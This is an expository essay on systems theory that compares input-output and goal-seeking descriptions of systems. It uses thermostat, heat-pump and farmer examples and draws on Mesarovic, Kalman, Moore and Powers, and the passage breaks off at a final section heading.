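# Describing a system by its goal or by its inputs and outputs: two kinds of description and what each predicts

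## Two ways to describe the same system

Scientists and engineers describe systems from the outside in two main ways. A terminal description, or input-output description, states which outputs follow which inputs. A goal-seeking description names a goal and explains the system's behavior as pursuit of that goal. Both are common in engineering, biology, psychology, economics and the study of artificial agents, and are often used for the same system.

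A room with a heater switched by a thermostat is about the simplest case. We can describe the system by a rule that the heater turns on below 19.5 degrees, turns off above 20.5, and stays as it was in between. Or we can say that the thermostat and heater keep the room near 20 degrees. Someone who watched the room through an ordinary winter week could write down either description and use it to predict the next ordinary week.

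Suppose somebody then leaves a window open. The rule is still correct, since the thermostat responds to each reading as it did before. But to predict the room's temperature or the fuel bill from the rule, one also has to know how fast the room now loses heat and work through the switching. One can predict more quickly from the goal that the room will stay near 20 degrees and the heater will run longer to keep it there. An observer might instead have made a table of outdoor temperatures and hours of heating, and found that the heater runs half the time when it is 5 degrees outside. This input-output description is wrong when the window is open, and it provides no way to work out the correction.

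Suppose the window is now shut, the heater is replaced with a weaker one, and the room loses 100 watts for each degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. At 5 degrees outside and 20 inside, it loses 1,500 watts, which is why the old 3,000-watt heater ran half the time. A 2,000-watt heater would run three quarters of the time and keep the room near 20, as one would expect from the goal. A 1,200-watt heater would run constantly, and the room would settle at 17 degrees. Someone who predicted 20 degrees from the goal would be wrong about the temperature but right that the heater would run constantly. The thermostat's rule also predicts that the heater stays on, because the reading is below 19.5.

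Even in this case, neither kind of description is clearly better, and much depends on which input-output description one picks. The rule from reading to heater still held after both changes, while the table from outdoor temperature to hours of heating failed after each.

### The basic vocabulary

The reason is that the two descriptions put the edge of the system in different places. A system is the part of the world someone has chosen to describe, and its surroundings are everything outside it that affects it or that it affects. Technical papers call the surroundings the "environment", which a course note from MIT OpenCourseWare defines as all that is external to the system. The same note defines an input as a quantity that the environment imposes on the system and an output, rather loosely, as any system variable of interest. If the system is the thermostat alone, the thermometer reading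 is the input, the heater setting is the output, and the room is part of the surroundings. If the system is the whole house, the outdoor temperature is an input and the hours of heating are an output. Opening a window therefore changes the inside of the second system but not the inside of the first.

An input does not always determine the output by itself. At exactly 20 degrees, the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm. Predicting the output also requires the state, which is a summary of past inputs that, together with the present input, determines the output. This thermostat's state is whether the heater is already on.

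The thermostat's output also affects its input, because the heater warms the room and so changes the next reading. This loop is called feedback. In *Lecture 1* of a course on control systems, Peet defines the feedback in a heating system as the desired temperature minus the sensed one, an error that the thermostat should drive to zero. Peet's other example is a person in a shower who turns the knob one way when the water is too cold and the other way when it is too hot. Both are examples of negative feedback, which shrinks the gap between the actual value and the desired one, whereas positive feedback widens it.

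A goal is what the system's activities are directed at, here a temperature near 20 degrees. An agent is any system described as choosing actions, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each situation. A policy is therefore one kind of input-output description, and the thermostat's policy is its switching rule. The same goal can require different policies. To keep the room near 20 degrees in a hot summer, a thermostat that controls a cooler instead of a heater has to switch it on when the reading is high.

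The word "terminal" comes from electrical engineering, where it means a point at which a device connects to the world. Willems's *Terminals and Ports* treats a circuit as a black box that interacts with its environment through wires "called terminals". An earlier Willems lecture, *The Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory* (2005), extended the word to the pins of mechanical parts, the ducts of fluid systems and the inputs and outputs of signal processors. A terminal description describes what happens at such points. It comes close to what systems engineers call a black-box view, which *Black-Box System* (2025), an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, explains as a view of a system by its inputs, outputs and transfer characteristics, with no knowledge of its internal workings.

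A terminal description mentions no goals, so it is unrelated to the "terminal goals" in writing on AI. Those are goals that are ends in themselves, as opposed to instrumental goals, which are means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, uses the phrase this way.

### Where the distinction comes from

The systems theorist Mihajlo Mesarovic named the two approaches. *General Systems Theory and Its Mathematical Foundation* (Mesarovic, 1967) presents the "terminal approach" alongside the "goal-seeking approach" and formally defines a goal-seeking system. It expands on his contribution to *Views on general systems theory* (Mesarovic, 1964), the proceedings he edited from a 1963 symposium.

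General systems theory, proposed by the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, looked for concepts that apply to machines, organisms and organisations alike. Drack and Pouvreau (2015), in *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, trace how it developed alongside cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The two fields started from different models but shared an interest in organisation and in behaviour that looks purposeful, which was the subject of a 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. The similarities that attracted people were real. For example, a body keeps its temperature and blood glucose near fixed levels, much as a thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature. Klir (1972), in *Trends in General Systems Theory*, describes an older kind of similarity, between electric circuits and mechanical or acoustical systems that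 obey equations of the same form. Engineers could apply methods developed for one kind of system to another.

Mesarovic did not think this older kind of description was enough. In his chapter of Klir's volume, he complains that people had mistaken general systems theory for a generalised circuit theory, and that this had helped to turn psychologists and biologists against it, since goal-seeking behaviour is central to their fields. He notes that the input-output approach was also called causal or stimulus-response, and the goal-seeking approach decision-making, problem-solving or teleological. He thought any system could in principle be described in both ways, and hoped that this might reconcile some old opponents, such as Skinner's behaviourism and Chomsky's structuralism.

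Fricks (1967), in *Structural Problems in Organization Theory*, tried both descriptions on part of a company, the executive committee in a well-known simulation of a firm. Each quarter the committee receives nine items of information, including a sales forecast, production costs and current profit, and issues seven, including a profit forecast, sales quotas and revised prices. Fricks grants that a terminal description could list every possible pair of input and output, but finds such a list inefficient and hard to build into larger models, and objects that it would hide the mechanism.

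The goal-seeking description takes a few lines. The committee forecasts next quarter's profit and sets a target equal to the average of several past quarters. If the forecast reaches the target, it publishes the plan. If not, it makes the next adjustment on a fixed list, such as lowering a cost estimate or raising a sales forecast, and computes the profit again, until the forecast is high enough. (Much of this amounts to revising the estimates until they look better.)

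Fricks requires only that a goal-seeking system try to reach its goal, not that it succeed, so the 1,200-watt heater in its 17-degree room still qualifies. The committee is a harder case, because the fourth and eighth adjustments on its list lower the profit target itself. Someone who took the average of past profits as the committee's fixed goal would predict well in good quarters and badly in poor ones. The looser goal of finding a plan that meets the current standard does stay fixed.

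### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who prefer one description to the other may mean that it is shorter, that it accurately describes what is inside the system, or that it predicts better.

Mesarovic's own argument for describing systems by their goals was mostly about economy. He wanted a description to give a "constructive specification", an efficient procedure for working out the unknown elements of a system from the known ones. He thought that for some systems nobody has a usable formula that leads from inputs to outputs, but a statement of the goal provides such a procedure. He says explicitly that the need for goals is technical, not philosophical. The input-output relation and the state still exist, but no one can conveniently write the relation down without using the goal.

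Whether a system contains a goal as a part depends on how it is built. Many thermostats have a dial whose position physically represents a target temperature, such as 20 degrees. A rock has no such part, but *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that one can view a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill, and even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, as having the goal of 20 degrees. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) instead models a thermostat without reference to goals, as a switch whose output follows its input immediately, with no memory or adaptation.

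Mesarovic wrote in Klir's volume that, within systems theory, there is little point in arguing whether a system is "actually pursuing such a goal or not", so long as the description works. Others have looked for goals in behaviour or in internal mechanisms. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines both kinds of attempt and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be right, but one can still test which description predicts better by comparing the forecast from each with what the system does, without first deciding whether the system has a goal.

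Whether a system has a goal doesn't determine whether describing it by one predicts its behavior. "It rolls to the bottom of the hill" is a short and fairly reliable forecast about a rock, which has no goal. The thermostat with the weak heater has a goal, shown on its dial, but the forecast that the room will reach 20 degrees is wrong.

### The claim about prediction

Two people can make the same observations of a system and describe it differently, one by its goal and the other by its input-output mapping. The main claim here is that the person who describes it by its goal will better predict its behaviour in new conditions, meaning conditions absent from the observations.

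The restriction to new conditions is essential because two complete and correct descriptions of the same relation agree about every input. Klir notes that Mesarovic's two specifications define the same relation between inputs and outputs, one explicitly and the other implicitly. Such descriptions can lead to different forecasts only when somebody extends them beyond what they were based on, or when the relation itself changes, as it did for the house when the window opened.

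Even then, the claim holds only under three conditions, which the heated room illustrates. The goal has to stay the same; if someone turns the dial down to 16, a forecast of 20 will be wrong. The system also needs the means to reach the goal in its new circumstances, which the room with the 1,200-watt heater lacked. Finally, the forecaster has to know something about those circumstances. The goal alone is enough to predict that the room will be near 20 degrees, but predicting how long the heater will run also requires knowing about the window.

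Finally, the forecaster has to have the right goal. A week of ordinary records fits "keep the room near 20 degrees" and "keep the thermometer near 20 degrees" equally well. But if someone puts a hot lamp beside the thermometer, the heater stays off while the room goes cold. A forecaster who assumed the first goal would wrongly expect the heater to turn on, whereas the rule linking the thermometer reading to the heater gives the correct prediction.

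## The input-output description and why it shifts with the surroundings

The simplest terminal description of a system lists the outputs that go with each input. Mesarovic states this using sets. Let X be the set of inputs the system could receive, Y the set of outputs it could give, and X × Y the set of all input-output pairs. A system is then a relation S on X × Y, meaning the set of those pairs that can occur. For the thermostat described earlier, X contains the thermometer readings and Y contains "on" and "off". S includes (18, on) but not (18, off), and it includes both (20, on) and (20, off).

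That double entry stops S from being a function, since a function gives exactly one output for each input. S becomes a function if each input is a reading paired with the thermostat's state. Mesarovic notes that anyone who treats S as a function is already using such pairs as its inputs.

Relations are extremely general. Casti (1980), in *Mathematical System Theory and System Modeling*, uses one to describe a street network, where a pair of intersections belongs to the relation if a car can legally drive between them in one block. Because relations are so general, one pair implies nothing about any other. Someone who has seen (18, on) can't infer (17, on) without assuming, for example, that the heater is on at every reading below some threshold. Casti therefore rates both relations and plain input-output maps as weak at prediction. To address this, Mesarovic looks for a simpler system, finite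 if possible, that generates the whole relation step by step. He calls these systems auxiliary functions, and they often require a state.

### Merging histories into states

Suppose a box receives a 0 or a 1 every second and has a lamp that is lit whenever the number of ones so far is odd. The output depends on the whole history of inputs, so a complete table needs a line for every history. There are 2 histories of length one, 4 of length two, 8 of length three and so on. A table for histories of up to 20 seconds therefore has 2,097,150 lines, and it doesn't list the output for the 21st second.

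With states, a description of a few lines covers histories of any length. The box has two states, odd and even. A 1 switches it from one to the other, a 0 leaves it where it was, and the lamp is lit in the odd state.

We found those two states by knowing the rule, but one can also define them from the table alone. Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, does so with an idea he credits to Nerode (1958), in *Linear automaton transformations*. Write f(w) for the output after a history w, and wv for the history w followed by further inputs v. Two histories w and w′ are Nerode equivalent if

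f(wv) = f(w′v) for every continuation v,

including the empty continuation, which adds nothing. In other words, no future input could ever bring out a difference between them. Kalman defines the states as the classes of equivalent histories.

For the lamp, the histories 1, 0100 and 10101 are equivalent. Each contains an odd number of ones, so whatever comes next, the lamp will be lit in all three cases or dark in all three. Two histories can differ in state even when their present outputs match. Suppose another box has a lamp that is lit when the number of ones is a multiple of three. The lamp is dark after one 1 and after two, but a further 1 lights it only in the second case, so these two histories belong to different states. This box has three states.

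Once we have the classes, we can construct the rest of the machine. To find the next state, we take any history in the present class, add the new input, and find which class the longer history falls in. It doesn't matter which history we pick, because equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same input follows both. The output is the value of f for any history in the class. Kalman remarks that this construction is surprisingly trivial in the abstract, although many problems of computing the states were still unsolved when he wrote.

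States defined in this way need not match anything inside the box. A single switch could drive the odd-number lamp, or a counter could store the exact number of ones while a circuit checks whether it is odd. Both boxes have the same two states even though they work differently inside, so a description with states is still a terminal description. Casti calls the state vector a "mathematical artifice" that mediates between inputs and outputs, but he also thinks it makes prediction possible. These views are compatible. If we had the complete f, covering every history of every length, the states would only shorten the description. If we have only a record of 20 seconds, they add the guess that the box will still behave as a two-state machine in the 21st.

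### What experiments on a closed box can settle

Kalman describes f as a highly idealised kind of experimental data, since it contains the result of every possible experiment that uses only the inputs and outputs. Real experimenters have to stop at some point, and the mathematician Edward Moore proved in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that this limits what they can learn. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is a different machine that would give the same results in that experiment but different results in some other one.

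We can easily build such a rival for the lamp by adding a hidden timer that disconnects the lamp after 1,000 seconds. Nobody who experiments for less than 1,000 seconds can tell the two boxes apart, whatever inputs they choose. But the rival needs roughly 2,000 states, compared with two for the original.

A limit on the number of states therefore lets an experimenter determine the box's behaviour in a finite number of trials. If the experimenter knows that the box has at most two states, and can restart it at will, trying every history of one, two or three inputs is enough to determine what the box will do forever. There are only 14 such histories, so 14 lines of the table determine all two million. For a box with at most n states, histories of up to 2n − 1 inputs are enough.

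The number of trials still grows quickly. With a limit of ten states, the same method uses 1,048,574 histories. Shortcuts exist for many machines, but Moore showed that none works for all of them. His example is a machine that, like a combination lock, gives a distinctive output only after one particular sequence of inputs, so an experimenter may have to try nearly all the sequences to find it. The limit on the number of states also has to come from outside the experiment, such as from knowledge of how the box was built.

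Biologists rarely have that knowledge. In *A Plea for More Theory in Molecular Biology*, Wolkenhauer, Mesarović (of the 1967 paper) and Wellstead treat a signalling pathway in a cell as a mapping from stimuli to responses. In their small example, the response substance activates another substance, which in turn increases the response. The response settles at a low level when the stimulus is weak and jumps to a high level when the stimulus passes a critical strength. If the stimulus lasts long enough, the response stays high after the stimulus stops, but after a shorter stimulus of the same strength, the response falls back. Two laboratories could therefore publish quite different response curves for the same pathway. Wolkenhauer and colleagues conclude that nobody can describe even this system unambiguously without exhaustive perturbation studies, which are far more expensive than biologists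 currently consider feasible.

Some parts of a system also stay hidden from every input-output experiment, however long it lasts. Kalman's decomposition theorem splits a linear system with finitely many state variables into four parts. Only the part that the inputs can influence and the outputs reflect contributes to the input-output behaviour. Tether (1970) adds that this part is the smallest system with the same input-output relations. For example, an input-output description of a radio would leave out a clock inside it that was connected to neither the controls nor the loudspeaker. The omission would not matter until someone wired the clock to turn the radio on in the morning.

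### Where terminal descriptions succeed

Terminal descriptions still work very well for circuits and in much of physics, where people often have good reason to assume a structure that turns a few measurements into a complete description. The most useful such structure is linearity, which means that doubling an input doubles the output, and that the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. If the system also behaves the same way at all times, its response to one brief pulse determines its response to every input.

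Suppose a pulse of size 1 produces outputs of 8, 4, 2 and 1 in successive seconds, and keeps halving. A pulse of size 3 will then produce 24, 12, 6 and 3. Two pulses of size 1, a second apart, will produce 8, then 4 + 8 = 12, then 6, then 3. Both inputs are new conditions that the experimenter never tried, and the terminal description predicts their results exactly without mentioning a goal.

Kalman (1963) posed the general problem of recovering a linear system from its observed response to a pulse, and called any system that reproduces the response a realization of it. The main result, which he states in the later lectures, is that the smallest realization is unique except for the choice of coordinates. In Casti's example, a single pulse of size 1 produces the outputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Two numbers are enough for the state. One is the sum of the inputs so far, and the other is the output,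 to which the machine adds that sum at each step. Infinitely many larger models would give the same outputs, but they contain parts that play no role in producing them.

Wolkenhauer and colleagues doubt that the modelling methods of physics and engineering will carry over easily to cells, where most relations are nonlinear and a protein's activity depends on its context. Another difficulty, unrelated to nonlinearity, affects even very simple machines.

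### When the measured law describes the surroundings

The difficulty arises from feedback. Imagine a heat pump that can warm or cool a room. It has a thermometer and a target of 20 degrees, and we'll measure all temperatures as degrees above 20, so that the target is zero. Let

- c be the room temperature, which is the controlled variable, the quantity that the system holds near a reference value;
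- r be that reference value, here 0;
- o be the output of the heat pump, positive for heating and negative for cooling;
- d be the disturbance, here the weather.

Two equations describe the loop. The room responds to both the heat pump and the weather:

c = g·o + h·d

Here g is the number of degrees by which a unit of output changes the room, and h does the same for the weather. The heat pump responds to the gap between the target and the actual temperature:

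o = K(r − c)

where K is how strongly it reacts to each degree of error. So K belongs to the heat pump, and g and h belong to its surroundings. Putting the first equation into the second gives o = K(r − g·o − h·d). Collecting the terms with o on one side, we get

o = K(r − h·d) / (1 + K·g)

If K·g is large, adding 1 to it makes almost no difference. K then cancels from the top and bottom, leaving approximately

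o ≈ (r − h·d) / g

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, derived this result for organisms in a more general form that allows nonlinear relations. The heat pump's reaction to a given input, which an experimenter might most want to measure, no longer appears in the law that connects the disturbance to the output.

A numerical example shows how little K affects the output. Let g and h both be 1, and let the weather be warm enough to heat the room by 10 degrees if nothing opposed it, so that d = 10. The output is −1,000/101, or −9.90, when K = 100, and −9.99 when K = 1,000. Replacing the heat pump with one that reacts ten times as strongly would therefore change the recorded output by less than one per cent. If K is 100 again but the heat pump is in a smaller room, where each unit of output has twice the effect, then g = 2 and h is still 1. The output is now −4.98,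 so the measured response has halved even though the heat pump itself is unchanged.

Powers calls the resulting mistake a "behavioral illusion". An experimenter varies a stimulus, finds that behaviour changes regularly with it, and concludes that the pattern describes the organism, when it may describe only the organism's surroundings. The earlier table relating outdoor temperature to hours of heating went wrong for much the same reason.

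The approximate law still depends on one property of the heat pump, the target r. Raising the target by one degree raises the output by about 1/g at every value of d. Someone who knows g and h can therefore work out the target from the measured law, but can learn very little about K.

The same loop has different input-output descriptions depending on which quantities one calls the input and the output. Each number in this table is the change in output per unit change in input, with h = 1 throughout.

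| Input → output | Formula | K = 100, g = 1 | K = 1,000, g = 1 | K = 100, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance d → heat pump output o | −h·K/(1 + K·g) | −0.990 | −0.999 | −0.498 |
| Reference r → heat pump output o | K/(1 + K·g) | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.498 |
| Disturbance d → room temperature c | h/(1 + K·g) | 0.0099 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 |
| Temperature reading c → heat pump output o, loop cut open | −K | −100 | −1,000 | −100 |

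Powers thinks that psychologists went wrong partly because they confused these labels. In the standard engineering diagram of a feedback system, made famous by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the arrow marked "input" is the reference value, because the user of a machine sets it. Psychologists took the arrow for a sensory stimulus. Powers argues that in an organism nothing outside sets the reference, and the sensory input is c, which barely changes when control is good. He also rejects the common idea that feedback systems control their outputs. The heat pump's output varies with the weather, while the temperature at its thermometer stays steady.

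His example from nature is a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head and which turns its head to follow a bug. In the stimulus-response account, the bug's image moves across the retina and excites nerves, which drive muscles that turn the head by exactly the right amount. Turning the head shifts the image as much as an equal movement of the bug does, but in the opposite direction, so the head angle will closely match the bug's angle in any bird with strong enough feedback. The straight-line relation between the two angles comes from this geometry, although it looks as if the bird contains a precisely calibrated chain of causes. The nerves and muscles may be nonlinear and may vary from hour to hour.

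Real tracking is slightly imperfect, and a small error multiplied by a large K is enough to turn the head. Powers therefore overstates his case when he says that the stimulus-response account contradicts itself because perfect tracking would keep the image still and leave no stimulus. The chain of causes from retina to muscle exists, but an experimenter who compares only the bug and the head can't learn much about it.

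In another of Powers's examples, an animal presses a lever for food. It acts to receive 2 pellets a minute, and the apparatus delivers one pellet for every n presses, so g is 1/n. The animal will press 20 times a minute at n = 10 and 60 times at n = 30. If the experimenter adds a free pellet every minute, pressing at n = 10 will fall to 10 a minute, and with two free pellets it will stop. Someone with only a table of n and pressing rates might conclude that harder schedules make animals more energetic. Powers says that observations of real animals agree with these predictions, at least in direction. The exact proportion can't hold indefinitely, because no animal can press a lever without limit, and he concedes that extreme schedules would add a disturbance of their own.

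It can be hard to tell whether a real finding is an illusion of this kind. When people draw or walk along a curve, they slow down where it bends sharply, in a regular way known as the power law of movement. Researchers generally think the law reflects the mechanisms that produce movement. Marken and Shaffer argued in *The power law of movement* (2017) that it was a behavioural illusion. Published replies by Zago and colleagues and by Taylor rejected the argument, and Marken and Shaffer defended it in *The power law as behavioral illusion* (2018). Powers's algebra can't settle such a dispute, because applying it requires knowing what the moving person is controlling, what disturbs it, and how strong the feedback is. Marken points out in *The Study of Living Control Systems* that the controlled variable is typically a function of many physical variables, so it may not be obvious to someone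 watching.

### Weak feedback, delays and open loops

The result depends on K·g being large. If K is 0.1 and g is 1, the output for d = 10 is −0.91. Doubling K changes it to −1.67, while doubling g changes it only to −0.83. When K·g is this small, the measured law mostly describes the system, as a stimulus-response psychologist would expect. At intermediate values, it describes both the system and its surroundings. Powers estimated a loop gain of at least 30 for most practised people in his tracking experiments, and at a gain of 30 the approximate law is about three per cent off. His estimate is for people deliberately controlling something on a screen.

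If the feedback is positive, K has a large effect. Powers calculates that strengthening positive feedback from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the amplification from 9 to 99, and that at 1 the system becomes unstable. He therefore expects such systems to be rare in nature.

If g is zero, there is no loop, o is simply K(r − h·d), and we can learn about the system from a terminal description in the ordinary way. For example, a sprinter's start has no effect on the sound of the pistol that set it off, and a pocket calculator's answer has no effect on the keys already pressed. Powers thinks it is impossible, in normal circumstances, to show that an organism's behaviour has no effect on the stimuli that supposedly cause it. That may be true if one counts every stimulus over a long enough period, but it is not true of the sprinter and the pistol.

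The derivation also ignores delays by assuming that the loop has already settled. Suppose the heat pump with K = 100 reads the temperature once a minute and jumps straight to the output the equation requires. The room starts 10 degrees too warm, so the output goes to −1,000. The room is then 990 degrees too cold, so the output goes to 99,000, and the swings keep growing. Powers shows that the loop can settle if the output moves only a fraction of the way towards its computed value at each step. In this case the fraction must be below 2/101, or about two per cent. With a fraction of one per cent, the output goes to −10, then −9.9, and then settles near −9.90, as the formula predicts.

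The formula holds for disturbances that change slowly compared with the system's reactions. When the weather changes faster than the heat pump can follow, the output lags, and the size of the lag depends on the heat pump as well as the room. A record of fast disturbances therefore does contain information about the system. Powers deliberately restricts his analysis to slower changes and leaves the fast ones to engineers, who care about the limits of performance.

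Someone who prefers terminal descriptions can also reply that Powers's experimenter measured at the wrong terminals. If the experimenter disconnects the heat pump's thermometer from the room and feeds in chosen readings instead, the loop is open and the output is just K(r − c). With r = 0, a reading of 0.1 degrees produces an output of −10 if K is 100 and −100 if K is 1,000. Two readings are enough to find both K and r. This description stays the same when the heat pump moves to another room, just as the thermostat's switching rule stayed the same when somebody opened a window.

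The reply is correct, and it limits what Powers's result can prove. Someone who has measured K and r in this way, and who knows that g is 2 in the smaller room, can calculate an output of −4.98 and a room temperature 0.05 degrees above the target. Someone who knows only the goal and the same facts about the room would predict an output of −5 and a temperature exactly on target, which is also a good forecast but slightly less accurate.

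Opening the loop is harder in practice than in theory. If K is 1,000, a false reading one degree from the target would require 1,000 units of output. A real heat pump couldn't supply that much, so the experimenter would only see it running at full power. The false readings have to be within hundredths of a degree of the target. Living things pose further problems. IAPCT's *Objections to PCT Answered*, a collection of replies to critics of Powers's theory, notes that injuries to the nerves that carry feedback at first cause greatly exaggerated movements and wild instability, and that other feedback paths, such as vision and touch, remain in place.

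One could instead leave the loop closed and compare the output with the small errors that remain in c. In the example, these are 0.099 degrees for K = 100 and 0.010 degrees for K = 1,000, and dividing the output by the error gives exactly −K. But this requires a thermometer precise enough to distinguish a tenth of a degree from a hundredth. With a household thermometer accurate to half a degree, both heat pumps would seem to keep the room exactly at its target, so an observer could not tell them apart.

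## The goal-seeking description, defined

To calculate with a goal such as "near 20 degrees", we need to know how near and in what weather. In the last part of his 1967 paper, Mesarovic gives a general way to specify both. He starts from a function S that gives one output for each input, as in a terminal description. He then splits the input into an action m, which someone or something chooses, and a circumstance u, which the chooser has to accept. M is the set of available actions, and U is the set of possible circumstances.

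For example, let the temperature y in a room be the outdoor temperature u plus the number of degrees m by which a heater warms the room:

y = u + m

A goal for this system has three parts:

- the performance function G, which gives a value to each combination of input and output, here the distance between y and 20;
- the tolerance function T, which gives the value to compare it with in each circumstance, here always 1;
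- the satisfaction relation R, which contains the acceptable pairs of performance and tolerance, here those in which the distance is no greater than the tolerance.

An input achieves the goal if its performance value and tolerance form a pair in R. For the room, this means |u + m − 20| ≤ 1. When it is 9 degrees outside, 10 degrees of heating brings the room to 19 and achieves the goal, but 9 degrees of heating brings it only to 18 and does not.

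This notation is more elaborate than one inequality needs, but it also covers other kinds of goals. For a firm, G could be profit, T a profit target, and R the relation "at least as large as". G can depend on the action as well as the result, for example by including the cost of fuel. Because T depends on u, the definition also allows for someone who accepts a colder room in a hard frost than on a mild day.

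### Acting without knowing the weather

Somebody may have to set the heater before knowing u. The uncertainty set U′ contains the circumstances that person has to allow for. Mesarovic says that an action satisfies the goal relative to U′ if it achieves the goal in every one of them. The system, the uncertainty set and the goal make up a decision problem, and any action that satisfies the goal relative to U′ solves it.

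If the outdoor temperature will be 9, 10 or 11 degrees, m = 10 is the only action that solves the problem. It puts the room at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. With less heating, the room would be below 19 on the coldest day, and with more, it would be above 21 on the warmest.

If the outdoor temperature can be anywhere from 8 to 12 degrees, no fixed setting works, because the coldest weather requires at least 11 degrees of heating and the warmest allows at most 9. In this room, a fixed setting works only if the outdoor temperature varies by no more than twice the tolerance.

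One remedy is to raise the tolerance to 2, which makes m = 10 acceptable because it keeps the room between 18 and 22. The tolerance needs to be 2 only when the outdoor temperature is outside the range from 9 to 11, so T(u) can remain 1 within that range.

The other remedy is to measure the outdoor temperature. With an exact thermometer, the heater can supply 20 − u and keep the room at 20. A much cruder instrument would also work, such as one that shows only whether it is colder than 10 degrees outside. If it is, the outdoor temperature is between 8 and 10, and m = 11 keeps the room between 19 and 21. If it isn't, m = 9 keeps it in the same range.

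Mesarovic accounts for such information with another function, which selects U′ from U, for example by prediction. He defines learning as a process aimed at reducing the uncertainty set, which the crude instrument does by narrowing a four-degree range to two degrees. He defines self-organisation as changing the functions that make up the goal-seeking description, such as G, T or the model of the process. By this broad definition, a system that relaxed its own tolerance from 1 to 2 would be organising itself.

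An action that satisfies the goal relative to U′ can still turn out badly if the real circumstance lies outside U′. Someone who expects it to be 9 to 11 degrees outside and chooses m = 10 solves the decision problem correctly, but if it is actually 4 degrees outside, the room will be at 14.

A choice can also go wrong when the person judging the result has a different goal from the one used to make the choice. Tanaka (1992), in *Anticipatory system and Systems failures*, models this with a controller that can observe only which group of states the world is in, not its exact state. The controller chooses its rules by a "prior" evaluation of those groups, and a separate "posterior" evaluation judges what happens in the exact state. His example is a nuclear power station, where the people living nearby may judge the outcome by a different principle from the one used to set the operating rules.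 In the room, the crude instrument can't distinguish 8 degrees from 9.9, so the heater supplies 11 degrees in both cases. That passes the heater's own test, but an occupant who wants to be within half a degree of 20 will be too cold when it is 8 outside.

### Decision-makers and loops

These definitions specify how to evaluate a choice but don't include anything that makes one. Mesarovic therefore adds a decision-maker, a system whose outputs serve as actions for another process and always solve that process's decision problem. He then gives two ways a whole system can count as goal-seeking.

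In an open-loop goal-seeking system, every input achieves the goal. A room with its heater fixed at 10 degrees of warming qualifies if the outdoor temperature always stays between 9 and 11, even though nothing in the room responds to anything. (A loose enough goal would let any system qualify.)

A feedback goal-seeking system has a process P and a decision-maker D connected in a loop. P determines the output from the action and the circumstance, D determines the action from the circumstance and the output, and both equations have to hold at once:

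y = P(m, u) and m = D(u, y)

In the room, P is u + m. For D we can use the strongly reacting heat pump described earlier, which supplies 100 degrees of warming for each degree the room is below 20, so m = 100(20 − y). Combining the equations gives 101y = 2,000 + u. The room is at 19.88 degrees when it is 8 outside and at 19.92 when it is 12. This decision-maker never measures the outdoor temperature, yet it keeps the room within one degree of 20 for any outdoor temperature from −81 to 121, provided the heat pump can supply up to 100 degrees of warming or cooling.

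Both of Mesarovic's definitions require a system to succeed in the circumstances under consideration, while Fricks requires only that it try. Mesarovic's definitions therefore exclude the 1,200-watt heater in its 17-degree room, if the tolerance is one degree and the uncertainty set includes that weather. Success is easier to check than trying, because once someone has stated the goal, an observer can compare it with the inputs and outputs. Saying that a system tries requires some account of how it chooses.

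### Good enough or best

Under the 1967 definition, any action that meets the standard in every circumstance is acceptable, even if another would do better. The economist Herbert Simon called this principle satisficing. Takahara, Nakano and Kijima (1978), in *Characterization of the Satisfactory Decision Principle*, say that Simon introduced it to explain how people really make decisions, and that Mesarovic gave it a mathematical form. They call the standard an aspiration level and, like Mesarovic, allow a different one for each circumstance.

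They compare satisficing with older rules for choosing under uncertainty. To see the differences, imagine a farmer who must choose a crop before knowing whether the year will be wet or dry, and who expects these profits:

| Crop | Wet year | Dry year | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 14 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Maize | 11 | 2 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Millet | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 9 |

Regret is the amount by which a crop falls short of the best crop for that year. A farmer who maximises the average plants rice, one who minimises the largest regret plants maize, and one who maximises the worst result plants millet. A satisficing farmer who wants at least 2 in either year will accept maize or millet, and has no reason under this rule to prefer one over the other.

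Takahara and colleagues prove that two of these rules amount to satisficing with a particular aspiration level. If the farmer demands at least 4 whether the year is wet or dry, only millet qualifies, and 4 is the best of the crops' worst results. If the farmer demands at least 11 in a wet year and at least 1 in a dry one, each 3 below the best possible result for that year, only maize qualifies.

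Maximising the average is different. Suppose three other crops earn 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 over two years. The average rule accepts the first two crops, which average 5, and rejects the third, which averages 4. To accept both of the first two, an aspiration level must be no higher than zero in each year, so it also accepts the third.

Satisficing only requires dividing actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and Takahara and colleagues value that simplicity. They concede that optimising is better when there is enough information. They also note that people usually raise their aspirations when they have more options, so a description with a fixed standard of acceptability may stop fitting when the options change.

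Mesarovic also allowed a goal-seeking system to minimise G instead of satisficing. His 1972 chapter for Klir's volume illustrates the goal-seeking approach with such a system, though he notes that it is only a special case. For every input, this system takes the action with the lowest value of G, and its output is whatever the process then produces.

We can apply this to the room by penalising both discomfort and heating, with G = (y − 20)² + m²/4. Whatever the outdoor temperature, G is lowest when the heater supplies four fifths of the warming needed to bring the room to 20. At 10 degrees outside, the heater supplies 8 and the room is at 18, and at 0 degrees it supplies 16 and the room is at 16. The goal therefore implies the input-output mapping y = 16 + 0.2u. Someone who recorded only the outdoor and indoor temperatures could find this mapping without thinking of discomfort or fuel. Mesarovic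 says that an observer generally sees only the inputs and outputs, and assumes the actions and their values because they make the description convenient.

### When no formula is available

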